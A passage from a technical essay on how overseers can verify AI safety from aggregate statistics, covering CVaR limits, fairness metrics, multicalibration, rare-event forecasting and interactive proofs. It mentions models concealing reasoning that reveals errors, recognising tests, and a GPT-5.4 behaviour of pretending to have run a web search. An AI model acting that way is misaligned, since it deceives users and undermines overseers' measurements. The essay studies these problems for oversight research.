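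However, the reward model rated the CVaR version less helpful than Safe RLHF, and the improvement was less clear on a separate set of adversarial prompts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model acting as judge, found the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of those prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, a gap well within the variation between training runs.

The next table applies five limits of zero to the model whose 1,000 responses are half at −10 and half at 5.

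| Quantity limited to zero | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −2.5 | Passes |
| Average cost, then rectified | 0 | Passes |
| 90% upper bound on average cost | −2.2 | Passes |
| Average of the worst 10% | 5 | Fails |
| Average of rectified costs | 2.5 | Fails |

A tail limit still lets safer responses within the tail offset unsafe ones. If harm scores never fall below −10 and unsafe responses score 5, limiting the average of the worst 10% to zero allows up to 6.7% of all responses to be unsafe, compared with 66.7% for the same limit on the overall average. Shrinking the tail lowers the allowed share further, until the limit applies to the single worst response and is pointwise again.

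### The same costs on different prompts

Chittepu and colleagues apply RAD and CVaR to costs pooled from all prompts. Used this way, the measures are law-invariant, meaning they depend only on how often each cost occurs, so they cannot distinguish two models that have the same costs on different prompts.

Suppose users send 20 prompts equally often. The first model always gives an unsafe response to one of them, perhaps a question about medication doses, and never to the other 19. The second model gives an unsafe response to every prompt 5% of the time. If unsafe responses have a harm score of 5 and all others have a score of −10, both models have the same average, percentiles and CVaR (the average score of the worst responses). For the worst 10% of responses, the CVaR is −2.5, so both models pass a limit of zero. But anyone who asks the first model the medication question gets a dangerous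 answer, however many times they ask.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a form of training that measures the tail, meaning the worst responses, separately for each prompt. The first model's worst 10% of responses about doses would average 5 and break the limit. The second model's worst 10% would average −2.5 for every prompt, so it would still pass. If a developer averaged these tail scores over the 20 prompts, the first model would also pass, with an average of −9.25, because the other 19 prompts would offset the dangerous one.

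### If no one can score a single response

The language-model methods above all need a cost for each response, except in Hounie and colleagues' safety task, which relies on labelled prompts. Even if the limit is an aggregate, the training signal comes from a cost model trained on people's case-by-case judgments. An overseer who cannot judge responses and has no one else's judgments to use has no obvious way to train that model.

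An overseer who has only the average cost can't calculate the rectified average from it, because an average of −2.5 could come from responses that all cost −2.5 or from the half-unsafe model in the table. If an outside body counted the unsafe responses, the overseer could tell whether a particular response was unsafe only if the count included none or all of them. With counts for many batches, the overseer could train a cost model by learning from label proportions, but any limit based on that model would inherit its mistakes.

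Even cost models trained on individual judgments make many mistakes. Dai and colleagues' models correctly classified between 84.5% and 95.6% of test responses as safe or unsafe. Pandit and colleagues found much worse results on their own prompts, which included attempts to trick the model and harmless questions with alarming words. They had human experts check a Safe RLHF model's responses to 1,000 prompts. The cost model flagged as unsafe at least 628 responses that the experts considered safe. It flagged one response for warning that social engineering is "dangerous and unethical".

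Pandit and colleagues partly blame the rankings. Five responses to a prompt give ten pairs to rank but only five safety labels, so the rankings can dominate training. A safe response may then get a positive cost only because the others were safer.

The cost models behind the high-confidence method and RAD learned only from rankings, which do not determine where zero lies or how costs on different prompts compare. An average limit depends on both. Rankings compare responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to every cost for one prompt would leave the rankings unchanged.

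Stricter limits are also more sensitive to random errors in the scores. Suppose the correct score for every response is −1, but the cost model scores half of them 3 too high and half 3 too low. The scores are then 2 and −4, which still average to the correct −1. The rectified average, which counts negative scores as zero, is 1, so the model breaks a limit of zero although every response is safe, and training would push it to change harmless answers. An overseer whose cost model is accurate only on average can therefore enforce a limit that lets safe responses offset harmful ones, but needs reliable judgments of individual responses to enforce a limit that rules this out.

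## How can a model pass every aggregate check and still fail individuals?

An overseer who cannot reliably judge single responses might impose more aggregate constraints, with separate limits for many features, combinations of features and groups of users. Each extra constraint rules out some bad models, but a model can meet a very large number of them and still be wrong every time.

### Even and odd strings

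Suppose a model answers questions about medication doses, half of them for children and half for adults. A model that always gives the right dose will give the child's dose in half of its answers, and so will a model that gives every child the adult's dose and every adult the child's dose. An overseer who checks only the share of patients who are children and the share of answers that give the child's dose cannot tell the two models apart.

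Here the overseer only has to check the two features together. The share of answers that give a child's dose to a child is 50% for the good model and 0% for the bad one. With more features, the overseer has to check larger combinations. Take all strings of three bits and sort them by whether they contain an even or odd number of 1s:

| Number of 1s | Strings |
|---|---|
| Even | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
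| Odd | 111, 100, 010, 001 |

Suppose one source picks at random from the three-bit strings with an even number of 1s, and another from those with an odd number. In both, each bit is 1 half of the time, and any two bits are both 1 a quarter of the time. Only the product of all three bits has a different average, 0 for the even source and 1/4 for the odd one.

The same is true for strings of any length *n*. Whatever the values of any *n* − 1 bits, one value of the remaining bit makes the number of 1s even and the other makes it odd. Every pattern of those *n* − 1 bits is therefore equally likely in both sources, so all moments that involve at most *n* − 1 bits agree. Yet the sources never produce the same string, because no string has both an even and an odd number of 1s.

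With 20 features, an overseer could check more than a million moments and find no difference between the even and odd sources. The only moment that differs is the share of outputs with all 20 features, which is about 1 in 524,000 for the even source and zero for the odd one, so detecting the difference this way would take a very large sample. But an overseer who thought to check whether the number of features was even could tell the sources apart from a single output.

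### A few memorised outputs can pass many tests

The parity example depends on a careful arrangement of outputs. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) reports a failure that needs no such arrangement. A GAN is a pair of neural networks, usually for making images. The generator produces images, and the discriminator scores both generated and real images to tell them apart. Training continues until the discriminator can do no better than guess.

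Arora and colleagues asked what the generator's success proves if the discriminator has a limited size. Consider a generator that has memorised *m* real images and picks one of them at random each time. Suppose the discriminator has *p* adjustable parameters. Then no setting of those parameters can separate the memorised images from the full range of real ones by more than *ε*, provided that

*m* ≥ *c p* Δ² log(*L L*_φ *p*/*ε*) / *ε*²,

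where *c* is a constant. The result assumes that the parameters stay within a bounded range and that a small change in them changes the scores by a limited amount, which *L* measures. It also assumes that the function that turns scores into a training objective stays between −Δ and Δ and changes at a limited rate, *L*_φ. It holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−*p*) over the choice of memorised images.

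A large enough random sample has nearly the same average as the whole population on any one test. A discriminator of limited size can run only a limited number of substantially different tests, so one moderately large sample can match the population on all of them. Suppose an overseer runs a million yes-or-no checks and accepts any model whose rates are all within five percentage points of the correct rates. By a standard bound for random samples, a model that only repeats 3,900 randomly chosen good answers would pass every check with 99% probability. With a billion checks, it would need only about 5,200 answers.

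Each memorised answer is good, but together they leave out many cases. If a condition affects one patient in 100,000, the 3,900 answers probably include none for a patient who has it. Arora and colleagues point out that giving the discriminator more real examples does not help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that success in this contest does not guarantee that the contest covers every aspect of the data.

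*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) proposes testing for repetition by drawing a batch of images and looking for duplicates. If batches of size *s* often contain one, the generator probably has only about *s*² distinct outputs. A model with 3,900 equally likely answers would produce a duplicate in about half of all batches of 74. The test can underestimate variety if one output is very common and the rest are diverse, though an overseer would want to know about the common output too. A discriminator that scores one image at a time cannot run this test because it never compares two outputs.

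Language models have a similar guarantee with similar limits. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that minimising the standard training loss produces text that is hard to distinguish from the training text. The guarantee covers only algorithms of limited size that examine a limited number of tokens, so larger differences could remain over longer passages.

### Equal rates and unfair treatment

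Fairness researchers met the same problem when they tried to define discrimination by comparing groups. The simplest definition, statistical parity, requires a decision-maker such as a lender to approve the same share of applicants from each group. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, give three examples that satisfy this requirement but treat individuals unfairly:

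- An organisation looking for talent recruits people who studied economics. In one group the strongest students choose finance, but in the other they choose engineering, so the organisation hires equal shares of both groups and gets the weaker members of one.
- A hostile employer deliberately picks unqualified members of a group, then uses their poor performance to justify discriminating against the group later.
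- An advertiser shows an advertisement to equal shares of two groups, but chooses people who are likely to want the product in one group and people who are not in the other.

By the exchange test, the approval rate is a stand-in here, because it matters which members of a group are approved.

Dwork and colleagues propose a constraint on pairs of people instead:

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

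Here *d*(*x*, *y*) measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, *M*(*x*) gives the probability of each outcome for person *x*, and *D* measures the distance between two such sets of probabilities. If two loan applicants differ by 0.05, their chances of approval can differ by at most five percentage points. The same rule could require a language model to refuse two requests at nearly the same rate if they are nearly equally dangerous.

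Someone has to supply *d* for every pair of requests, which Dwork and colleagues count among the hardest parts of their approach. An overseer who cannot tell how dangerous a request is may also be unable to tell whether two requests are equally dangerous. The rule also permits a model that refuses every request with 30% probability, because that model treats all requests alike.

Individual and group fairness can also conflict. Dwork and colleagues show that their rule guarantees nearly equal approval rates for two groups only if the groups are similar as measured by *d*. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) proves that, under two assumptions, the best predictor with equal group rates must break a rule of this kind. One assumption is that the rates were not already equal.

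### Scenarios that no rate can tell apart

Statistical parity ignores who would repay a loan. Hardt, Price and Srebro therefore propose equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Equalised odds requires equal approval rates across groups among people who would repay, and among people who would not. A lender that approved qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other would fail this test. Running the test requires data on true outcomes as well as decisions.

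Hardt and colleagues also show that some questions about fairness remain open even when the true outcomes are known. They describe two lenders whose applicants come from two equally large groups, one in which 88% of people repay and one in which 12% do.

The first lender has a financial record for each applicant, which is a noisy signal of whether that person will repay. The most accurate score adds one point to the record for members of the group that repays more often and subtracts one point for members of the other group. Two people with identical records of 0.5 can get scores of 1.5 and −0.5 only because they belong to different groups.

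The other lender uses income as the score, and repayment depends only on income. The groups have different incomes, but two people with the same income always get the same score.

Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that group, outcome and score have the same joint distribution for both lenders. Every rate an overseer could calculate from these three quantities is identical, however much data there is, so the overseer cannot find out from them whether a lender penalises people for their group. Hardt and colleagues note that even access to the lender's inputs helps little unless the overseer knows what the inputs mean or makes assumptions about what causes what.

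### Balanced attributes, unbalanced combinations

An overseer can also miss unfairness by checking one attribute at a time. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population divided equally by race and gender, and a classifier that approves only Black men and white women.

| Approval rate | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
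| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

This is the parity example again. If 1 stands for "Black", "man" and "approved", the classifier produces only the strings with an odd number of 1s, which are 111, 100, 010 and 001. Deciding each application by coin toss would give the same approval rates for each race and each gender.

The overseer can also check combinations of attributes, but with 18 yes-or-no attributes, there are more than 260,000 ways to combine all 18. Searching through the groups is harder than getting enough data, because the overseer can use one sample for every group, and the sample size needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

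Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is as hard as weak agnostic learning, where some rule in a known class predicts noisy labels better than chance and the learner must find a rule that also does so, perhaps by a smaller margin. This is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple combinations of attributes. But the connection also means that ordinary learning methods can find such subgroups whenever they work well on the data. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search a dataset on communities and crime for groups defined by weighted combinations of 18 attributes. They trained classifiers that had approximately equal false-positive rates across those groups and still made useful predictions.

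They also point out that no imperfect classifier can treat every possible subgroup equally, because it is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it misclassified.

### Calibration and the base rate

A checker can be well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the actual rates, without reading any claims. If 300 of 1,000 claims are false, a checker that gives every claim a 30% probability of being false is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the false ones.

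*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes how a lender could pass a calibration check and still harm people, by giving every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average probability of repaying. The prediction is calibrated for the group, but members who are very likely to repay get the same low score as everyone else in the group.

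Calibration can also hide opposite errors on different topics. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers questions about US state capitals and academic citations. Suppose it states 70% confidence in every answer, but gets 95% of the capitals and 45% of the citations right. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the errors offset each other, as harm scores do in safety compensation, and the model is perfectly calibrated overall. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in commercial models, which were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. These errors cancelled only partly, so the models were still overconfident on average.

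A predictor usually cannot satisfy both calibration and equalised odds, so requiring both is not a general solution. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the conflict with rain forecasts. A forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain every day in one city and 20% in another, and it rains on 8 days out of 10 in the first and 2 out of 10 in the second. The forecasts are calibrated, but on days without rain the average forecast is 80% in the first city and 20% in the second. The forecaster could equalise those averages only by making the forecasts less accurate or by knowing in advance which days would be dry.

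### Requiring calibration on many overlapping groups

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues keep calibration but require it within every group in a large family, an idea they call multicalibration. For every group *S* in the family and every predicted probability *v*, the requirement is roughly

|E[*y* | *f*(*x*) = *v*, *x* in *S*] − *v*| ≤ *α*,

where *f*(*x*) is the prediction for case *x*, *y* is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if not, and *α* is the allowed error. The groups can overlap, so a claim might count as "about medicine", "states a dose" and "cites no source" at once. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024), which applies the idea to single claims within long answers, notes that separate groups would be easy to handle, since one could calibrate each on its own.

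The algorithm looks for a group and a predicted value where the prediction is too far from the actual rate, corrects the prediction for those cases, and repeats. Among the 1,000 claims, 60% of the 200 dose claims and 22.5% of the other 800 are false. A checker that gives every claim a 30% chance of being false is 30 percentage points too low on dose claims, so the algorithm raises those predictions to 60%. If the remaining claims also form a group, it lowers their prediction to 22.5%. With more groups it would continue, perhaps by separating claims that cite a source from those that do not.

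Each correction reduces the average squared error by the share of cases it affects times the square of the change. Correcting the dose claims reduces it by 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018, and correcting the others reduces it by another 0.0045, so the error falls from 0.21 to 0.1875. Since the error cannot fall below zero, the process must end.

This also explains why multicalibration doesn't have to make predictions less accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that, for any set of predictors, there is a multicalibrated predictor whose average squared error is less than 6*α* above that of the best predictor in the set. Statistical parity has no such guarantee, since it can rule out even a perfect predictor.

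The algorithm needs only rates, not individual verdicts. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe it as a series of questions about how common an outcome is in a chosen subset, so an outside body could answer them while keeping the individual verdicts private. But each correction changes the predictions and therefore which subsets to ask about next, so a fixed list of published totals would not be enough. Usually, the overseer estimates the rates from a sample of individually labelled cases.

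*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) states a related goal as a test. A distinguisher, which is a program from a chosen class, receives a case and either its real outcome or a simulated one. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) explains that the simulated outcome is drawn at random using the predicted probability. The predictor passes if no distinguisher in the class has responses to real and simulated outcomes that differ by more than *ε*. If the distinguishers also receive the prediction, one of them can check for dose claims that had a 60% prediction and turned out to be false. A predictor that passes that test is approximately calibrated on dose claims with a 60% prediction.

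*Outcome Indistinguishability* argues that if the class contains every efficient program, not even the most sceptical scientist could refute the predictions by observation alone. The predictions could still be far from the truth in individual cases. For example, if 30% of claims are false but no efficient program can tell which, a checker that gives every claim a 30% probability of being false passes even this test.

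### How much data and computation does this take?

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows how much labelled data multicalibration needs when the number of groups can grow as the allowed error shrinks. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) extends the analysis to predictors that must also get the spread or the tail of the outcomes right in each group. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

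| What must be accurate | Cases needed for error *ε* | Extra data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Average, over all cases | 1/*ε*² | 4 times |
| Average, in every group | 1/*ε*³ | 8 times |
| A percentile and the average beyond it (CVaR), in every group | 1/*ε*⁴ | 16 times |
| Average, variance and skewness, in every group | 1/*ε*⁵ | 32 times |

The amount of data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, so an overseer can add many groups without needing much more data. The running time of the original algorithm, however, grows in proportion to the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that multicalibration, like the audits of Kearns and colleagues, is as hard as weak agnostic learning, so there is unlikely to be a much faster method that works for every family of groups.

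Practical methods do not list the groups. *MCGrad* (2025) uses decision trees to find where predictions are off. Companies can run it on very large systems. In live tests, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, which applies one correction to all predictions, on 24 of 27 models.

### Hidden errors in language models' answers

In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) give the clearest example of opposite errors in a language model. They estimated how likely each answer from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, was to be correct, and calibrated the estimates by topic. For computer-security answers with estimates between 70% and 80%, the average estimate was 76.1% and the actual accuracy was 74.7%, so a check by topic and confidence would have found almost nothing wrong.

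Fedorova and colleagues then looked at the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. Only 50.0% of its final answers were correct when it had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% when it had not. The average estimate was about 76% in both cases. The figures imply only 87 answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is large.

They used another language model to label properties of the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim, and added these properties as groups. The next table shows the average squared error of the estimates on new questions from four benchmarks (lower is better).

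| Groups used for calibration | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

On three of the benchmarks, grouping by reasoning helped more than grouping by topic. An overseer who had grouped only by topic, which seems the more obvious choice, would have missed much of the improvement.

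*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to language models that compare two responses. Such judges may favour the response in a certain position, the longer response or one from their own model family. The method, CaLLM, learns corrections from human preferences and a numerical summary of each pair of responses. Across five datasets, it reduced the median calibration error by about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family, and raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average. These improvements did not require specifying the biases in advance, but adding groups for them reduced the error for length by roughly another third.

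### Patterns outside the chosen groups

Multicalibration protects only the groups in the chosen family. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* proves that a judge can be perfectly calibrated on everything its numerical summary reveals and still be badly wrong about a group the summary misses. Suppose people always prefer the first response in one-tenth of comparisons and prefer it 44.4% of the time in the rest. A judge that always reports 50% is calibrated overall but off by 50 percentage points on that tenth.

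Checking a larger family of groups catches more failures but can still miss some. Suppose each claim has 20 independent yes-or-no features, each present half of the time, and a claim is false exactly when an odd number of the first four features are present. A checker that always predicts 50% is then perfectly calibrated on all 9,920 groups that an overseer can define with up to three features. Adding the groups defined by four features would expose the pattern, but it would raise the total to 87,440 groups and still miss a similar pattern that depended on five features. Using every combination would take about 3.5 billion groups, most of them too small to measure.

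Small groups get weaker protection even when they belong to the family of groups being checked. Fedorova and colleagues use a definition in which the allowed squared error is *α* divided by the group's share of all cases. If *α* is 0.001, predictions can be off by about 4.5 percentage points for a group that makes up half of all cases, and by about 32 points for a group that makes up 1%. A group that makes up 0.1% has no protection. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explain that protecting every subgroup would essentially require perfect predictions, which no one can learn from a small sample.

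The guarantee also depends on labelled cases that resemble the ones the model will handle. A predictor calibrated on trivia questions may be unreliable on politics. Fedorova and colleagues found that groups based on reasoning carried over fairly well between their four benchmarks, but these all consist of questions with known answers.

They also never use the corrected estimates to train the model, so their method gives it no reason to change how it writes its reasoning. If an overseer instead rewarded the model for high estimates, it could learn to stop mentioning rival answers without becoming more accurate, and its errors would then no longer fall in the group that had revealed them.

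## What does it take to verify a rate, and what do spot checks add?

The methods so far take the overseer's number as given, but its source matters. If the overseer got it by judging a random sample of outputs, someone could judge individual cases, and using the aggregate only saves work. Outside knowledge, such as a survey finding that one patient in 100,000 has a disease, shows how often a model should diagnose it, but not how often it does. Recorded totals, such as refunds or complaints, reflect the model's actual outputs without anyone having to judge them. But they miss errors that people don't notice or report, such as a false claim that a reader believes.

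### How many outputs does an overseer have to judge?

Suppose an overseer judges *n* randomly chosen outputs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the overseer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*.

For 3,000 outputs, the limit is 0.1%. At that limit, a model that writes ten million outputs a day could still fail 10,000 times a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the overseer would have to judge 30 million outputs, or three full days of the model's work, and find no failures.

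Common failures take fewer samples to measure than rare ones. If 30% of 1,000 randomly sampled claims are false, the margin of error is about 2.8 percentage points either way, and sampling 4,000 claims would halve it.

These figures assume a perfect judge. If the judge misses half of all failures, a clean sample of 3,000 supports a limit of only 0.2%. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of good outputs, a sample of that size will contain about 30 false alarms and, at a true failure rate of 0.1%, about three real failures.

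A low overall failure rate can also hide a high rate in a small group. If a group makes up 1% of outputs, a sample of 3,000 includes only about 30 from that group, and finding no failures among them shows only that the group's rate is below about 10%. To check that every group's rate is below 0.1%, the overseer needs a large sample from each. Each sample must also be larger when there are more groups, because every extra group is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. The table shows how many outputs the overseer must judge without finding a failure to be 95% confident about every group at once.

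| Separate groups | Judged outputs per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 5,300 | 53,000 |
| 100 | 7,600 | 760,000 |
| 1,000 | 9,900 | 9.9 million |

If the groups overlap, one judged output counts towards several of them, and the total depends mainly on the size of the smallest group.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that if a behaviour is much rarer than one in *n*, a sample of *n* will almost always contain no examples. The sample then looks the same whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) says that plain sampling cannot estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It adds that an estimate that is too low can hide a real failure, while one that is too high can waste auditors' effort.

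In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test prompt by estimating how likely it is to produce a harmful response. A prompt that produced a safe response might still produce a harmful one once in 10,000 tries. They estimate this probability either by sampling many responses or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful text. They then use the ten riskiest prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompt would be in a much larger set.

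The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the study of how the largest values in a sample behave. Let *p* be the probability of harm that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Each time *n* grows tenfold, −log₁₀ *p* often shrinks by a roughly constant factor. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a probability of harm above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ *p* has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again, the forecast is about 0.2% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, and another such step gives about 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

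When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst-case risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. They tested increases in the number of prompts of up to a thousandfold, which is far smaller than the increase from a test set to billions of real queries. They also assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution.

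Even when that assumption holds, the test set can be too small to include the most dangerous kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a prompt type that occurs once in a hundred million. A million test prompts would probably include none, while ten billion real ones would include about 100. When they applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word for all eleven models.

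A better forecasting formula won't help if common prompts carry little information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead train the model so that its riskiest responses follow the forecast line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst risks. But it needs a large set of inputs that includes the rare kind, so it offers no assurance about kinds of input that nobody has collected.

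Trying each prompt only once can also give a misleading result. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. On a single try, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 tries at each, it had responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. Their estimator needs 10 to 20 times fewer responses than plain repetition, for example about 500 for a probability near one in 10,000. But innocent rewording sometimes changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

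Another approach reaches rare behaviour in stages. If each stage keeps the most extreme tenth of cases and looks for more like them, six stages reach one case in a million. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a method of this kind to estimate how often models write extremely long responses, with as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts came from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary. They caution that the results are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

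### Can an untrusted party help?

An overseer may have only a few samples of a model's behaviour when the company has millions. The company could do most of the measuring, but it may have reasons to lie. Theoretical computer scientists have worked out how much such a party can help someone who doesn't trust it.

Their work builds on distribution testing, which studies how many samples it takes to tell whether an unknown distribution has a given property or is far from having it. Suppose outputs fall into *N* categories. Biswas, Bun and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles*, explain that learning every category's share takes on the order of *N* samples, but testing whether all the shares are equal takes only about √*N*. The tester can look for repeats, which are more frequent when some categories are more common than others. Telling a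 nearly even distribution from a clearly uneven one is much harder and takes about *N*/log *N* samples. With a million categories, and ignoring constants, the first test needs about 1,000 samples and the second about 72,000.

In an interactive proof, a verifier with few samples questions a prover who knows the whole distribution but may lie. *Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) showed that with only about √*N* samples, where *N* is the number of possible categories, a verifier can check claims about how many categories occur, how evenly they are spread and how far their shares are from equal. Without a prover, each of these tasks takes about *N*/log *N* samples.

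*How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2025) extends this to almost any property that a computer could check efficiently from a full list of the probabilities. The prover first commits to one such list, using cryptographic hash functions that prevent later changes. The verifier uses its own samples to test whether the list is close to the real distribution, then asks questions about the list. If the prover's claim is far from true, the verifier will almost certainly reject it.

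The protocol assumes that a cheating prover has limited computing power and cannot break the hash functions. More importantly for an overseer, it assumes that the verifier can draw its own samples from the real distribution. Herman and Rothblum note that verification is impossible without such samples. An honest prover still needs about *N* samples, so the protocol shifts most of the work to the prover.

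The verifier also has to send its samples to the prover. In *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026) ask why a verifier that distrusts a company's claims should trust it with sensitive data. They design proofs that limit what the prover can learn about any one item in the sample. They find that, under strict privacy limits, a verifier in a single exchange gains essentially nothing by basing its questions on its sample instead of sending random bits.

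Even with a prover, a verifier that can only draw samples needs about √*N* of them for most properties of interest. Biswas and colleagues get below this limit by also letting the verifier pick two categories and find out which is more common, and by how much. The verifier still needs a reliable figure for the actual share of at least one category, because it can't distinguish some models by comparisons alone. If one model spreads its outputs evenly over 30 categories and another over 1,000, any two categories that a model uses are equally common, so a prover could pass off one model as the other.

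In these protocols, the prover must answer each new verifier separately. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, replace this exchange with a certificate that a company publishes once. They treat training as a series of *k* statistical questions about the data, each of which may depend on earlier answers. The company publishes its answers, and any user can check them against their own data. Checking takes a number of samples proportional to log *k*, while training from scratch takes about √*k*. For 10,000 questions, that is about 9 samples to check and 100 to train, ignoring constants and the required accuracy. If the certificate passes, the result is valid for that user's data, even if the company trained on different data.

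For a single failure rate, a prover hardly reduces the number of outputs the overseer must judge. Provers greatly reduce the samples needed for distribution testing when there are many categories, but here there are only two, failure and success. Confirming a rate to within *ε* takes on the order of 1/*ε*² judged outputs with or without a prover. The overseer must also be able to tell whether each sampled output is a failure, and that judgment may be too hard.

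### Does a measured rate hold in use?

A rate measured before release may not match the rate afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model rewrite the last response, and used another model to grade the results for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same grader to real traffic.

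For GPT-5.4, the simulation usually predicted rates to within a factor of two to five. Among the 13 large changes where it could be compared with tests based on deliberately difficult prompts, it predicted the direction of 12 correctly, while the tests got seven right. But in the main statistical comparison, it did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, where the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live system, such as how tools behaved, rather than from changes in what users asked.

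The same grader produced both the forecasts and the real rates, so agreement between them doesn't show that either is correct. If the grader missed half of all failures in both, the forecast would look just as accurate.

For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though updates to the model's instructions may explain part of this. An overseer who measures a rate only at release could therefore be relying on an outdated figure within weeks.

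The sample may also leave out important uses. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Their rates don't cover this excluded traffic, where dangerous requests could be more common.

Models can often tell a test from real use. When Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked which were tests, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from each traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. In one group of tests for scheming, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 27% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. These figures mean that a traditional test is not a random sample of the model's ordinary work, so the sampling arithmetic doesn't carry over from one to the other. They don't measure how much a model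 changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.

An outside overseer often depends on the audited company for evidence. If a company can leave 0.1% of outputs out of its records, even a perfect check of everything else can't rule out a failure rate of 0.1%. Public data avoids this dependence but gives less accurate forecasts. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average when they used public conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.8 when they used recent private data.

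### Adding a few judgments to many aggregates

Spot checks can settle questions that totals cannot. The three checkers described earlier each flagged 300 of 1,000 claims. If the overseer judges ten randomly chosen flags from each checker, all ten will be on false claims for the perfect checker, about three for the random one and none for the perverse one. The random checker has less than one chance in 100,000 of getting all ten right. To show that at least 90% of a checker's flags are right, the overseer needs about 30 spot checks that find no mistakes. The overseer should choose the cases at random after the outputs are fixed, so that nobody can prepare them in advance.

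A few labels are also enough to choose between very different explanations. Agreement rates can be consistent both with a judge that is right 90% of the time and with one that is wrong 90% of the time. Checking whether most of the judge's verdicts on five claims are right would identify the correct explanation 99% of the time.

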